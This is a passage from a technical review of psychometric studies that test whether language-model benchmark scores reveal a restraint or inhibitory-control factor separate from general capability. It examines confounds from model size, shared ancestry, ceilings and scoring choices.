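In a separate comparison of benchmark pairs, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, correlated at .79, and those in different categories at .68. The gap is in the same direction as in the clustered matrix but much smaller, so it may reflect modest group factors. But some pairs had only five models in common, and a correlation of .73 across five models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −.43 to .98.

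A 2026 extension of Epoch's index replaces the single scale with four axes, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does. However, only 6% of the possible scores exist. Repeated runs also agreed on the axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each model in a series is probably better than the last. The data also include groups of people, who find abstract puzzles easy and science questions hard, so the axes partly reflect differences between people and models.

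### Comparing structures item by item

The studies discussed so far used one score per benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead used the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions from six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered instruction following (IFEval), a mix of hard tasks (BBH), mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about short stories (MuSR) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The researchers repeatedly sampled the questions, fitted six possible factor structures to each sample, and averaged the results.

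| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, uncorrelated | .09 | .95 |
| One general factor | .06 | .90 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | .05 | .94 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | .05 | .73 |
| Bifactor | .05 | .95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | .04 | .77 |

The AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers the researchers had set aside. It is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one, so guessing gives .50. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which does well on both measures, although the third structure in the table is almost as good.

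The single-factor model's RMSEA of .06 would look fine on its own, but comparing it with the more flexible structures shows that the benchmarks share something beyond that factor. However, a benchmark's name is an imperfect guide to what its questions share. The more flexible structures still fit well when the researchers randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks.

### The general factor over time

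Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at whether the general factor changes as models develop. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Later models tend to be better at everything, which inflates this figure. It fell to 77% after he removed each benchmark's linear trend over time.

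The share also fell over time, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released over the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it was 64% among later models, but that group had only four models. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers turned to different architectures and training methods.

A smaller spread in general capability could produce the same decline. Suppose a general factor accounts for 90 units of variance in one group of models and everything else accounts for 10. In a second group, where the variance in general capability is a third as large, the general factor would account for 30 units and everything else would still account for 10. The general factor's share would fall from 90% to 75%, even though the models were no more specialised.

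Krakauer also reports that, after he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −.24. He takes this as evidence that models trade one ability against another, but much of the pattern follows arithmetically from removing the component. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remaining variance is the same for all five benchmarks, the correlations must average −1/(5 − 1), or −.25. An analyst who added a restraint test to such a battery could easily find an apparent trade-off between restraint and mathematics for the same reason.

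### Why the number of factors varies

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Burnell and colleagues mixed base models with instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning correlated with higher reasoning scores (r = .44) and lower language modelling scores (r = −.50). The mixture therefore helped to separate the two factors. Ruan and colleagues analysed only base models, so their main results could not show a difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

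The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. The language modelling factor comes from four tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, and none of the other studies used such tests. Claudiness depends on agent tasks that no study included in 2023. Burnell and colleagues note that the results of any factor analysis depend on its tasks, and that finding other abilities may require new kinds of task.

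The rules for choosing the number of factors also differ, and some make a second factor nearly impossible to find. In Krakauer's main analysis, the first component accounts for 4.50 of the five units of variance, which leaves about half a unit for all the other components combined. A second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.48 to pass parallel analysis. It would have failed whatever the benchmarks measured, so its failure is not evidence for a single factor. Even after he removed the time trend, only about 1.15 units were left for the components after the first.

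The ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' study leave a little more room for a second factor. The first factor accounts for about 7.5 of the ten units of variance, which leaves about 2.5 for the other nine dimensions. In random tables of that size, the second eigenvalue is usually between 1.2 and 1.3, so a second factor would need about half of the remaining variance to pass the standard version of parallel analysis. A restraint factor that affected two or three of the ten benchmarks would be unlikely to pass.

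### What the benchmarks leave out

Most capability benchmarks don't test inhibitory control, because they give models no tempting response to withhold. When a model fails a competition mathematics problem, a coding task or a graduate-level science question, it is usually because it cannot work out the answer.

Nearly every test would require some inhibitory control if the definition were broad enough to include rejecting an attractive wrong option in a multiple-choice question or dropping a promising approach in a long proof. Any variance the tests shared because of it would then become part of the general factor. Something similar happened in human research, where inhibition merged with the common executive factor.

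Most of these benchmarks also encourage guessing over restraint, because they score declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. Tests where declining is correct are mostly found in safety benchmarks, which these studies largely leave out.

On a fairly generous reading, the following benchmarks demand restraint in some of their questions:

| Benchmark | Response to hold back |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A popular misconception, for example about cracking knuckles |
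| BBQ | A stereotyped guess, when the text does not say who did something |
| SimpleBench | The obvious answer to a trick question |
| IFEval and IFBench | A usual way of writing that the instructions rule out, such as using commas |
| τ-Bench | An action that a customer wants but company policy forbids |

As far as the published benchmark lists show, no study in this group includes more than two of these tests in its main factor analysis. Burnell and colleagues include TruthfulQA and BBQ, and Haznitrama and colleagues include IFBench and τ-Bench. Ruan and colleagues include only TruthfulQA, and Hardy and colleagues include only IFEval. Epoch AI lists SimpleBench among the main benchmarks in its first component. Ilić and Gignac include none. Krakauer collected IFEval scores for only four of his 39 models, and none of his five core benchmarks is one of these tests.

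Two tests are not enough to establish a factor. Suppose that an analyst has removed the general factor, and that tests 1 and 2 still share an amount $r_{12}$. If a restraint factor explains this, its loadings on the two tests must satisfy

$$\gamma_1\gamma_2 = r_{12}$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. In the clustered matrix, $r_{12}$ was .20 for Stroop and flanker. Loadings of .45 and .45 would produce it, but so would .80 and .25, or .25 and .80. The analyst couldn't tell which test the factor mainly reflects. A third test adds two more equations and only one more unknown, so there is a single solution (apart from the sign):

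$$\gamma_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

A value of .20 for each pair gives a loading of .45, as in the original example. With only one restraint test, there is no equation, and any restraint the test measures cannot be separated from everything else peculiar to it.

The single general factor in these studies is therefore not evidence against a restraint factor. Similarly, finding one factor across tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and history would not be evidence against a separate ability to sing in tune.

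### Looking for restraint in the results

These batteries could not establish a restraint factor, but their smaller factors might contain hints of one. The best hint in the early work is that TruthfulQA and BBQ had the two highest loadings on the reasoning factor, 1.03 and 1.01. Burnell and colleagues suggest that doing well on them may require models to work out the answer on the spot and avoid stored knowledge that would mislead them, which is close to the definition of inhibitory control.

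However, the correlations don't support a separate factor, because the two restraint tests correlated about as strongly with school arithmetic as with each other. TruthfulQA and BBQ correlated at .96, while the arithmetic test correlated at .97 with BBQ and .92 with TruthfulQA. Much of this correlation probably comes from the two InstructGPT models, which were far ahead on the whole group of tasks.

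The other second and third factors are harder to interpret as restraint. The smaller factor in Ilić and Gignac's model consists of reading and knowledge tests. Krakauer's second component contrasts school arithmetic and coding with competition mathematics and science. The agentic benchmarks at one end of Claudiness may require some restraint, since an agent has to stick to its task and avoid unwise actions over many steps, but they also require it to plan, use tools and recover from errors. The benchmarks at the other end, such as video questions, don't reward a lack of restraint.

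IFBench and τ-Bench loaded on Haznitrama and colleagues' general factor at .86 and .82, which leaves 26% of the variance in IFBench and 33% in τ-Bench unexplained. If the two benchmarks share only the general factor, they should correlate at about .70 (.86 × .82). A clearly higher correlation would suggest that they also share something else, which could be restraint or the ability to keep track of detailed rules.

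The same researchers gave ten models a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Several recent models matched or beat people on the text version, unlike the 2024 models that de Langis and colleagues tested. Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores on the harder text version with scores on a test of how well models handle a change of task mid-conversation. Both tests require a model to set aside what it was doing, but the scores correlated at only .24.

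With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from −.46 to .76, so the result is compatible with a strong link or none. Eight of the ten models scored between 88% and 96% on the task-change test, which left little variation to correlate.

The factor specific to IFEval in Hardy and colleagues' bifactor model is the closest to a restraint factor. IFEval tests whether models can write text that meets conditions a program can check, such as a minimum length or the absence of commas. After the researchers controlled for the general factor and for how developers had tuned each model, the IFEval factor was almost unrelated to model size. It depended mostly on tuning. Models with a chat template, which usually means they were trained to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on it than those without one.

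A skill that depends on training and hardly at all on model size fits what one might expect of restraint if it were separate from general capability. But some of the difference may come from the chat template, which gives a tuned model its instructions in the format it was tuned on. Because IFEval is a single benchmark, its factor also includes everything specific to that benchmark, such as counting words and producing the right layout.

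A better test would use the answers to individual questions. Some IFEval instructions forbid commas or particular words, while others require a keyword or a title. If the factor reflects restraint, scores on the prohibitions should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the requirements. They should also correlate with TruthfulQA and BBQ scores across the same models more than the general factor explains.

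## Model size, shared ancestry and small samples

Psychologists developed factor analysis for samples of people, where one person's Stroop score is almost no help in predicting another's. Language models are often closely related, and they differ in size, which affects nearly every score.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) doubts that models form a statistical population. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, new models replace old ones within months, and parameter count predicts models' scores on most tasks, whereas people have no comparable measure.

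Selective release alone can create a negative correlation between restraint and knowledge. Suppose the two are unrelated among the models a developer trains, and the developer releases only the half with the higher combined score. A released model with poor restraint must then be knowledgeable. If both scores are normally distributed, they correlate at −.47 among the released models.

### What size alone can do

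The partial correlation between two tests removes the influence of model size. If tests 1 and 2 correlate at $r_{12}$, and their correlations with size are $r_{1s}$ and $r_{2s}$, it is

$$r_{12\cdot s} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}\,r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1s}^2)(1-r_{2s}^2)}}$$

Suppose that two restraint tests correlate at .70, and that each correlates at .80 with size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size alone would produce a correlation of .80 × .80, or .64, so little of the .70 is left:

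$$\frac{.70 - .64}{1 - .64} = \frac{.06}{.36} \approx .17$$

Hou and colleagues tested models ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and the main dimension in the scores is closely tied to scale.

Controlling for size may not be enough, though, because parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's capability. Kearns found that scores on 19 reasoning tasks correlated at .64 on average across 4,395 open models, and at .48 after removing the effect of size. A single general factor could produce both averages, so the .48 doesn't show that there are several abilities independent of scale. Suppose each task loads on that factor at .80 and size correlates with it at .70. Each task then correlates with size at .56, and any two tasks correlate at .64 before the correction and (.64 − .56²)/(1 − .56²), or .48, after it.

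The assumed correlation of .70 is realistic. Size correlated at .70 with the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found, and it explained 47% of the variance in the largest factor in Kearns's data, equivalent to a correlation of about .69. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained only 25% of the variance in the general factor. A researcher who controls for size alone could therefore find a "restraint factor" that is really the part of general capability that size doesn't explain, so tests of other abilities are still necessary.

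### A factor model with size built in

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, combines two older approaches. Ordinary factor analysis, as in the capability studies by Burnell and by Ilić and their colleagues, allows for measurement error but ignores size. The scaling-law approach of Ruan and colleagues relates capabilities to scale, but it extracts them with principal components, which have no error term. In the combined model, size influences the capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

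$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k \qquad\qquad x_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $w_k$ is the effect of size on capability $k$, and $u_k$ is the part of that capability that size doesn't explain. Restraint would be a separate factor only if its $u_k$ were substantial and shared by several restraint tests.

Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy changes slowly near chance and near 100%. Leaving out two constants that shift and stretch the scale, an accuracy of $a$ on a test with a guessing rate of $c$ becomes

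$$\log\frac{a - c}{1 - a}$$

On a test with two answer options, an accuracy of 75% becomes 0, 95% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 3.9. The increase from 95% to 99% therefore counts almost as much as the increase from 75% to 95%.

The 19 tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems that includes spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns fitted five factors with and without the transformation, and with and without model size. With neither, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. With both, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor and Ilić and Gignac's general factor are both stand-ins for scale.

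The results don't support that conclusion very well. With the transformation but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. All three factors in the full model still correlate with size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each. A general factor may have been spread across them.

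Including size did not improve the absolute fit either. With transformed scores, the CFI was .984 without size and .978 with it, and the RMSEA rose from .062 to .068. Size did improve the AIC and BIC, which weigh likelihood against the number of parameters in the statistical model. But these indices should improve whenever size helps to predict scores, and nobody disputes that it does.

Kearns then tested prediction by holding out each task in turn. The statistical models estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, learned from the weakest 80% of language models how those capabilities relate to the held-out task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. On the transformed scale, the mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model predicted better than principal components on 12 of the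 19 tasks, but the difference in error was not significant (p = .64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events.

Kearns calls the model the first to extract interpretable and generalisable capabilities from a large set of benchmark results. *Sloth* (2024) had already proposed a model in which a language model's size and amount of training data shape a few underlying skills, which determine its benchmark scores. Neither model has yet provided evidence about restraint, and none of Kearns's 19 tasks tests it. But the equations could be useful in a study with several restraint tests.

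### How many independent models there are

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, add ancestry to this kind of model. They write the abilities of model $i$ in family $l$ as

$$\theta_i^{(l)} = \alpha_l + \beta^{\mathsf T} x_i^{(l)}$$

where $\alpha_l$ is what the whole family has in common and $x_i^{(l)}$ contains the model's size and training data. They prove that the estimates become reliable as the number of families grows, even if the number of models in each stays fixed. They also caution that families are a "working grouping" and not a probability sample. One drawback for studying restraint is that two models from the same family with the same size and training data get identical abilities, so the equation misses differences due to later tuning unless the analyst adds tuning to $x$.

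A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much related models add. If $N$ models come in families of $m$, and models in the same family correlate at $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The Hou and colleagues sample has 54 models in 23 families, or about 2.35 per family. If $\rho$ is .6, the effective sample size is 54/1.81, or about 30. If two restraint tests correlate at .30, the 95% confidence interval would run from .04 to .53 with 54 independent models, but from about −.07 to .60 with 30, which includes zero.

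The .6 is an assumption, and strictly speaking the formula applies to averages, not correlations. If scores on each test correlate at .6 within families but the two tests are otherwise unrelated, the effective number for their correlation is closer to 36. The interval then runs from −.03 to .57, which still includes zero. Uneven family sizes reduce the effective number. If one family had ten models and the other 22 families had two each, the original estimate of 30 would fall to about 22.

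Testing more models from the same families adds little. With 23 families and a $\rho$ of .6, the effective sample size cannot exceed 23/.6, or about 38, however many models each family contains. Very large samples call for caution for the same reason. The leaderboard that supplied Kearns's 4,395 models covers 64 architectures, but the fit statistics treat every model as independent.

Hou and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole families, so that related models enter or leave the sample together. They still had to decide what counts as a family. They merged 28 labels into 23 families by combining versions of the same series, but some models have mixed ancestry. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models, for instance, started from Qwen's weights and were trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model.

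Shared ancestry can also bias a correlation. If one developer trains all its models to be cautious, they will score high on every restraint test that rewards caution, and scores on those tests will correlate across the whole sample even if they don't correlate within any family. Comparing each model only with others in its family would remove this effect, but it would also hide any real inhibitory control that the developer's training had produced across the family.

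### Ceilings and mixed generations

When nearly every model passes a test, its correlations usually weaken. Such ceilings can also produce a factor that doesn't correspond to any ability.

Suppose every pair of tests in a battery has an underlying correlation of .60, the underlying abilities are normally distributed, and the researcher records only whether each model passes. If 84% of models pass each of two easy tests, the results correlate at about .35, but the correlation falls to about .18 if 84% pass one test and only 16% pass the other. With enough tests, factor analysis would find one factor for the easy tests and another for the hard ones, although a single ability could explain all the underlying correlations. Text versions of restraint tests are often easy for strong models. GPT-4o, for example, got a perfect go/no-go score. An analyst who combined these tests with hard mathematics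 and science exams could easily mistake the factor for easy tests for inhibitory control.

Kearns's transformation reduces this problem by stretching the top of the scale, but it can't recover differences between models that all score 100%, and the formula gives no finite value for that score.

Mixing old and new models can also create a correlation. If two tests are unrelated within each generation, but newer models score 2 standard deviations higher on both, the tests correlate at .50 in a sample with equal numbers of old and new models. Mixing generations can hide a real relationship too. If the tests correlate at .50 within each generation, but newer models score 2 standard deviations higher on one and 2 lower on the other, the overall correlation is −.25.

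Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for each generation, which leaves them with even fewer models.

### Why a good bifactor fit proves little

A bifactor model can fit well despite many of these distortions. With only three restraint tests, the restraint factor's three loadings can match any three positive leftover correlations exactly, unless a loading would have to be impossibly large. A shared answer format, one developer's cautious models or a common ceiling could all produce the same perfect fit as inhibitory control. With four tests, four loadings must reproduce six correlations, and with six tests, six loadings must reproduce 15, so a larger battery gives the model more chances to fail.

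The bifactor model also has an advantage over its closest competitor, in which a general factor $g$ acts on the tests through narrower factors such as restraint. For a test in group $k$, that model is

$$x_j = \lambda_j F_k + e_j \qquad\qquad F_k = \beta_k g + u_k$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$x_j = \lambda_j\beta_k\, g + \lambda_j u_k + e_j$$

This is a bifactor model restricted so that the ratio of general to group loadings is the same for every test in a group. An ordinary bifactor model drops the restriction, so its $\chi^2$ can't be worse, but some of the improvement will come from fitting noise. Hardy and colleagues' flexible structures, for example, fit well even on shuffled questions. Predicting scores in held-out families, as Hou and colleagues do, is a stricter test because fitting noise in one set of families should not help predict scores in another.

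### Rating the demands of tasks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025 preprint, published in Nature in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Factors depend on which models and benchmarks a researcher includes, so they describe that collection and not any one model. An ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, causes no variation and so can't appear as a factor. Zhou and colleagues believe this helps to explain why studies of successive generations of models have found different numbers of factors.

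If every model in a study were excellent at withholding responses, no restraint factor would appear, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models lacked inhibitory control. Researchers need to compare a collection of models to find out whether those that pass one restraint test also pass others. This dependence on the sample doesn't make the question meaningless, but an answer from 2024's models may not hold for 2026's.

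Zhou and colleagues' alternative is to rate the tasks. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which the researchers estimate from questions where no other demand is higher. They fit a logistic curve,

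$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \ell)}}$$

where $\ell$ is the level of demand, $\theta$ is the ability and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%, and adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would drag that below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change it either.

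The ratings also predict performance. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a classifier on that model's own results, with the ratings as inputs. According to the ADeLe Team, the classifiers' AUCs on questions from unseen tasks ranged from .73 to .85.

None of the 18 scales measures inhibition. The closest in the rubrics that Zhou and colleagues published with the Nature paper is attention and scan, which covers finding a target among distractors, such as an X in a row of Os. Another scale covers picking out relevant information. A third covers knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and one of its examples is a request to explain how to make gold by boiling blonde hair and bronze, which a model should refuse. These scales involve distraction and abstention, but none rates how strongly a question prompts a habitual answer. A single Stroop item would probably get low ratings on all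 of them, so the method would predict success even for a model that usually reads the word instead of naming its color.

Zhou and colleagues designed their system to be extensible, so researchers could add a scale for temptation. If the new ratings improved predictions of one model's errors beyond what the existing 18 scales achieve, withholding a response would be a distinct difficulty for that model. This test would not require assumptions about a population of models. To find out whether the difficulty is general, researchers would have to estimate the effect of temptation on one kind of restraint task and use it to predict errors on another.

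*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that the scoring method treats each scale almost in isolation. If a model strong in formal science but weak in natural science fails a question rated 4 for formal science and 3 for natural science, its formal science score falls. Similarly, a model that gives a tempting wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem might lose points for mathematics. The best questions for a temptation scale would be easy in every other respect, as Stroop and flanker items are meant to be.

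## A 54-model test of groupings taken from human tasks

CogBattery comes closer than any other study to a direct test of a restraint factor in language models. Hou and colleagues posted it in July 2026 and revised it in November. They gave 54 models from different developers three tests of restraint and ten tests of other abilities, and included a check on model families left out of the analysis. Psychologists' groupings of the tasks did not reliably help predict how a new model family would score. But that result covers five groups together, and only one of them concerns restraint.

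### Tasks, models and people

| Group | Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span | Repeat digits forwards or backwards |
| | N-back | Say whether a letter matches the one two or three steps back |
| | Operation span | Check equations, then recall letters |
| Cognitive control | Stroop | Name the colour label and ignore the word |
| | Flanker | Give the direction of the middle arrow |
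| | Go/no-go | Answer PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD for others |
| Episodic memory | Word list | Recall a list several times, then recognise its words |
| | False memory | Pick out studied words among related and unrelated new ones |
| | Source memory | Say who provided a piece of information in a story |
| Social reasoning | False belief | Answer questions about where things are and where characters believe they are |
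| | Recursive mindreading | Answer questions about mental states at up to seven levels |
| Metacognition | Calibration | Answer two-choice questions in French and rate confidence |
| | Wagering | Classify strings from an artificial grammar and bet low or high |

All 54 models have open weights. Three, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, reason before answering, and the other 51 answer directly. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output, and collected 366,606 responses. An invalid response counted as an error, so a garbled answer on a no-go trial became a false alarm. Only 120 responses were invalid, so this rule can't have affected the results much.

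No group of people has taken all 13 tests, so the human data come from several studies. The data for digit span, n-back and the three control tasks come from a single project, and the models completed trial sequences that its participants had seen.

### Errors on the control tasks

The table compares the average errors of people and models on the control tasks and on two other tasks with a tempting wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling whole model families and don't include uncertainty in the human averages.

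| Measure | People | Models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors with conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 32.0 (24.7 to 44.8) |
| Flanker: extra errors with conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 6.5 (−0.6 to 13.7) |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 21.4% | 25.4% | 4.0 (−6.5 to 19.1) |
| 2-back: false alarms to ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% | 25.7 (15.9 to 34.1) |
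| False memory: extra false alarms to related words | 45.7 points | 16.4 points | −29.3 (−36.7 to −21.7) |

Stroop has by far the largest gap among the control tasks. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and label agreed to 55.5% when they clashed. On clashing items, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, or about 84% of their errors. People made far fewer errors, and in about 56% of them they answered with the word.

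So the models were mostly not answering at random. But a model that failed to identify which of the two colours to report would make the same mistake. If it chose the word or the label with equal probability, it would score 100% on matching items and 50% on clashing ones, which is fairly close to the averages.

The nine largest models made no false alarms on the go/no-go test, so the other 45 must have averaged about 30% to produce the overall rate of 25.4%. The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't distinguish among those nine, and any correlation it has with other tests comes from differences among the smaller models and from the gap between them and the largest.

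The tasks in the last two rows of the table also involve restraint, although they belong to the memory groups. In 2-back, models often answered MATCH to letters that matched nothing recent, and 16 models gave nearly the same answer throughout. In the false-memory task, people were much more likely than models to "recognise" a new word related to the studied ones. If inhibitory control is general, it should help with these tasks too. A restraint factor would then span more than one of the five groups, and Hou and colleagues' test of the groups could miss it.

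### Two dimensions in the scores

To analyze structure, Hou and colleagues reduced each task to one score per model. The Stroop score averages accuracy on matching and clashing items, the flanker score averages accuracy on matching, clashing and neutral items, and the go/no-go score is $d'$. They avoided interference scores partly because of the low reliability that Hedge, Powell and Sumner described in *The reliability paradox*.

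Average accuracy is a poor measure of inhibitory control. A model that gets 100% of matching Stroop items and 48% of clashing ones scores 74%, the same as a model that gets 74% of both, even though the first has 52 points of interference and the second has none. In the flanker task, two thirds of the score comes from items without conflict.

The researchers found two dimensions in the table of 54 models and 13 scores. The first correlated at .797 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size explains about 64% of the variation along it. The second factor was unstable, so it would be unwise to name it after restraint or any other ability. (Larger models were not consistently closer to people, either, so the first dimension doesn't measure how human-like a model is.)

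The scoring method can also produce a factor. An earlier version of the study, called CogArena, tested 55 open models with different items for the same 13 tasks. When the researchers scored every task by accuracy, parallel analysis kept one component. A second component appeared when they replaced accuracy on seven tasks with scores closer to what each task is supposed to measure, such as interference for Stroop and flanker.

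N-back (−.51) and flanker (−.50) were at one end of the component, and the word list (.33) and source memory (.24) were at the other. The researchers concluded that the component separated kinds of score and did not reflect a cognitive ability. Researchers often score restraint tests as differences and other tests as plain accuracy, so they could easily mistake such a component for a restraint factor.

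### Predicting an unseen family

The main test measures whether a model family's scores on related tasks improve a prediction that already uses the family's general level. An example is predicting the Llama family's score on the go/no-go task.

The researchers first average the scores within each of the 23 families and set Llama aside. From the other 22 families, they compute the first principal component of the 12 tasks other than go/no-go. They then fit a line that predicts a family's go/no-go score $y$ from its position $p$ on that component:

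$$\hat y = a + b\,p$$

A second equation adds the other two control tasks:

$$\hat y = a' + b'p + c\,r$$

Here $r$ is the family's average on Stroop and flanker after removing what the general component explains. The coefficient $c$ will be positive if families that do better on Stroop and flanker than expected from their general level also do better on go/no-go. The researchers enter Llama's $p$ and $r$ in the two equations and compare the predictions with its actual go/no-go score, which they did not use to fit either equation.

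Repeating this for every family and task gives 23 × 13, or 299, pairs of predictions. The gain is the proportion by which the extra term reduces the typical error:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{with group}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{general only}}}$$

Root mean square error (RMSE) fell by 3.02%, so a typical error of .80 standard deviations would fall to about .78. The interval for this reduction includes zero.

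Almost any extra information about a family might improve predictions a little, so Hou and colleagues also compared the psychologists' groups with arbitrary ones. There are 600,600 ways to divide 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two. Of these, 14.62% predicted at least as well as the psychologists' grouping, which is weak evidence that the psychologists' grouping is better than an arbitrary one.

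Neither figure is specific to inhibitory control, because the gain is an average over 13 tasks, only three of which are control tasks. If all tasks started with equal errors, and the groups reduced error by 10% on the three control tasks but not on the other ten, the overall gain would be about 2.2%. The observed gain of 3.02% could therefore occur with a useful control group and four useless ones, or with no useful groups at all.

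A narrower, more informative comparison would be between the 6,300 groupings that keep Stroop, flanker and go/no-go together and the rest of the 600,600. If the three tasks share something beyond general capability, those 6,300 groupings should predict the control tasks better than the others do.

Some of the other groups may be weak because of how the tasks work in text. In the wagering task, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. A model that does this scores .5 if it has both right and wrong answers, however well it can judge its own knowledge. In the word-list task, the list stays in the model's context, so recalling it is partly copying. If the metacognition or memory group predicted nothing, the overall gain would be lower, but this would not be evidence about restraint.

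### The same five tasks in people

A second analysis concentrates on the control tasks much more. In the project that supplied the human data for those tasks, 345 people completed Stroop, flanker, go/no-go, digit span and n-back. None of the other human samples in the study took more than one control task. For people and models separately, the researchers took the average correlation between tasks in the same group and subtracted the average correlation between tasks in different groups:

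$$\delta = \bar r_{\text{within}} - \bar r_{\text{between}}$$

The five tasks form ten pairs. Four pairs are within a group: three consist of two control tasks, and the fourth is digit span with n-back. The other six each combine a control task with a memory task. The contrast $\delta$ therefore mostly measures whether control tasks correlate more strongly with each other than with memory tasks.

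$\delta$ was .158 in people and −.022 in models. Among the models, then, tasks from the same group were on average no more closely related than tasks from different groups. The difference between people and models is uncertain, so the study doesn't establish that their structures differ.

The fourth within-group pair, digit span and n-back, could hide a cluster of control tasks in the models. If the six between-group correlations average .50, the four within-group correlations must average about .48 to give a $\delta$ of −.022. The three control pairs would then average only .40 if digit span and n-back correlate at .70, but .57, a modest cluster, if they correlate at .20. A low correlation between digit span and n-back is plausible because so many models gave nearly constant answers on 2-back. In CogArena, digit span also correlated at .65 with the logarithm of model size across 20 models,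 while n-back correlated at only .12.

The human result of .158 may have little to do with inhibition. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) describes the project that the 345 people come from. The researchers gave 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires to 522 people online. Their exploratory factor analysis of 129 task measures produced five factors, none of which was an inhibition factor.

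Go/no-go $d'$ loaded on a factor for fast information processing. Digit span was in a cluster of measures that depended mostly on another factor, for tasks that give people time to use a strategy. This difference could make Stroop, flanker and go/no-go correlate more strongly with each other than with the memory tasks in people, even if inhibition contributed nothing. The models had no time limit, so there would be no reason to expect the same pattern in their scores.

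Eisenberg and colleagues also found a separate factor for caution. Caution on the ordinary trials of stop-signal tasks formed its own cluster, apart from caution on other speeded tasks. They take this to mean that people use a different strategy when they know they may have to stop. If so, restraint tests could correlate with each other because people approach them in the same way. However, the clusters were somewhat sensitive to small changes in the analysis.

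### Interference scores and targeted prompts

CogArena offers some evidence on whether interference scores would have changed the result. Its grouping contrast was .08 (95% interval −.01 to .15) with accuracy scores for all 13 tasks, and −.02 (−.11 to .05) with interference or similar scores on seven of them. Adding the groups increased the prediction error for unseen families by 1.8% with accuracy scores and by 4.7% with the alternative scores.

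Unreliable measurement doesn't seem to explain this, because reliability in CogArena was .70 for Stroop interference and .65 for flanker interference. But the choice of score mattered for individual tasks. Flanker accuracy correlated at only .21 with the flanker interference score across models, so models rank quite differently on the two.

The Stroop items are a bigger problem. In CogArena's version, models had to report how many times a number word appeared, but the printed example includes the answer, stating that the word ONE "appears 7 times" before the question. Models averaged 92%, and only seven of 20 showed the expected conflict effect. An interference score from a test with so little conflict can't measure inhibitory control, however reliable it is. The current Stroop items produce plenty of conflict, but the main analysis uses average accuracy rather than an interference score.

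Hou and colleagues also tried to influence performance on one group of tasks at a time. They took two models from each of six families and wrote five kinds of advice, one for each group, without giving away any answers. The advice for the control tasks was to rehearse the rule. Every model did every task with each kind of advice, with a neutral text of the same length, and with no added text. If the control tasks depend on a shared ability to keep a rule active, rehearsal should help them more than it helps the other tasks.

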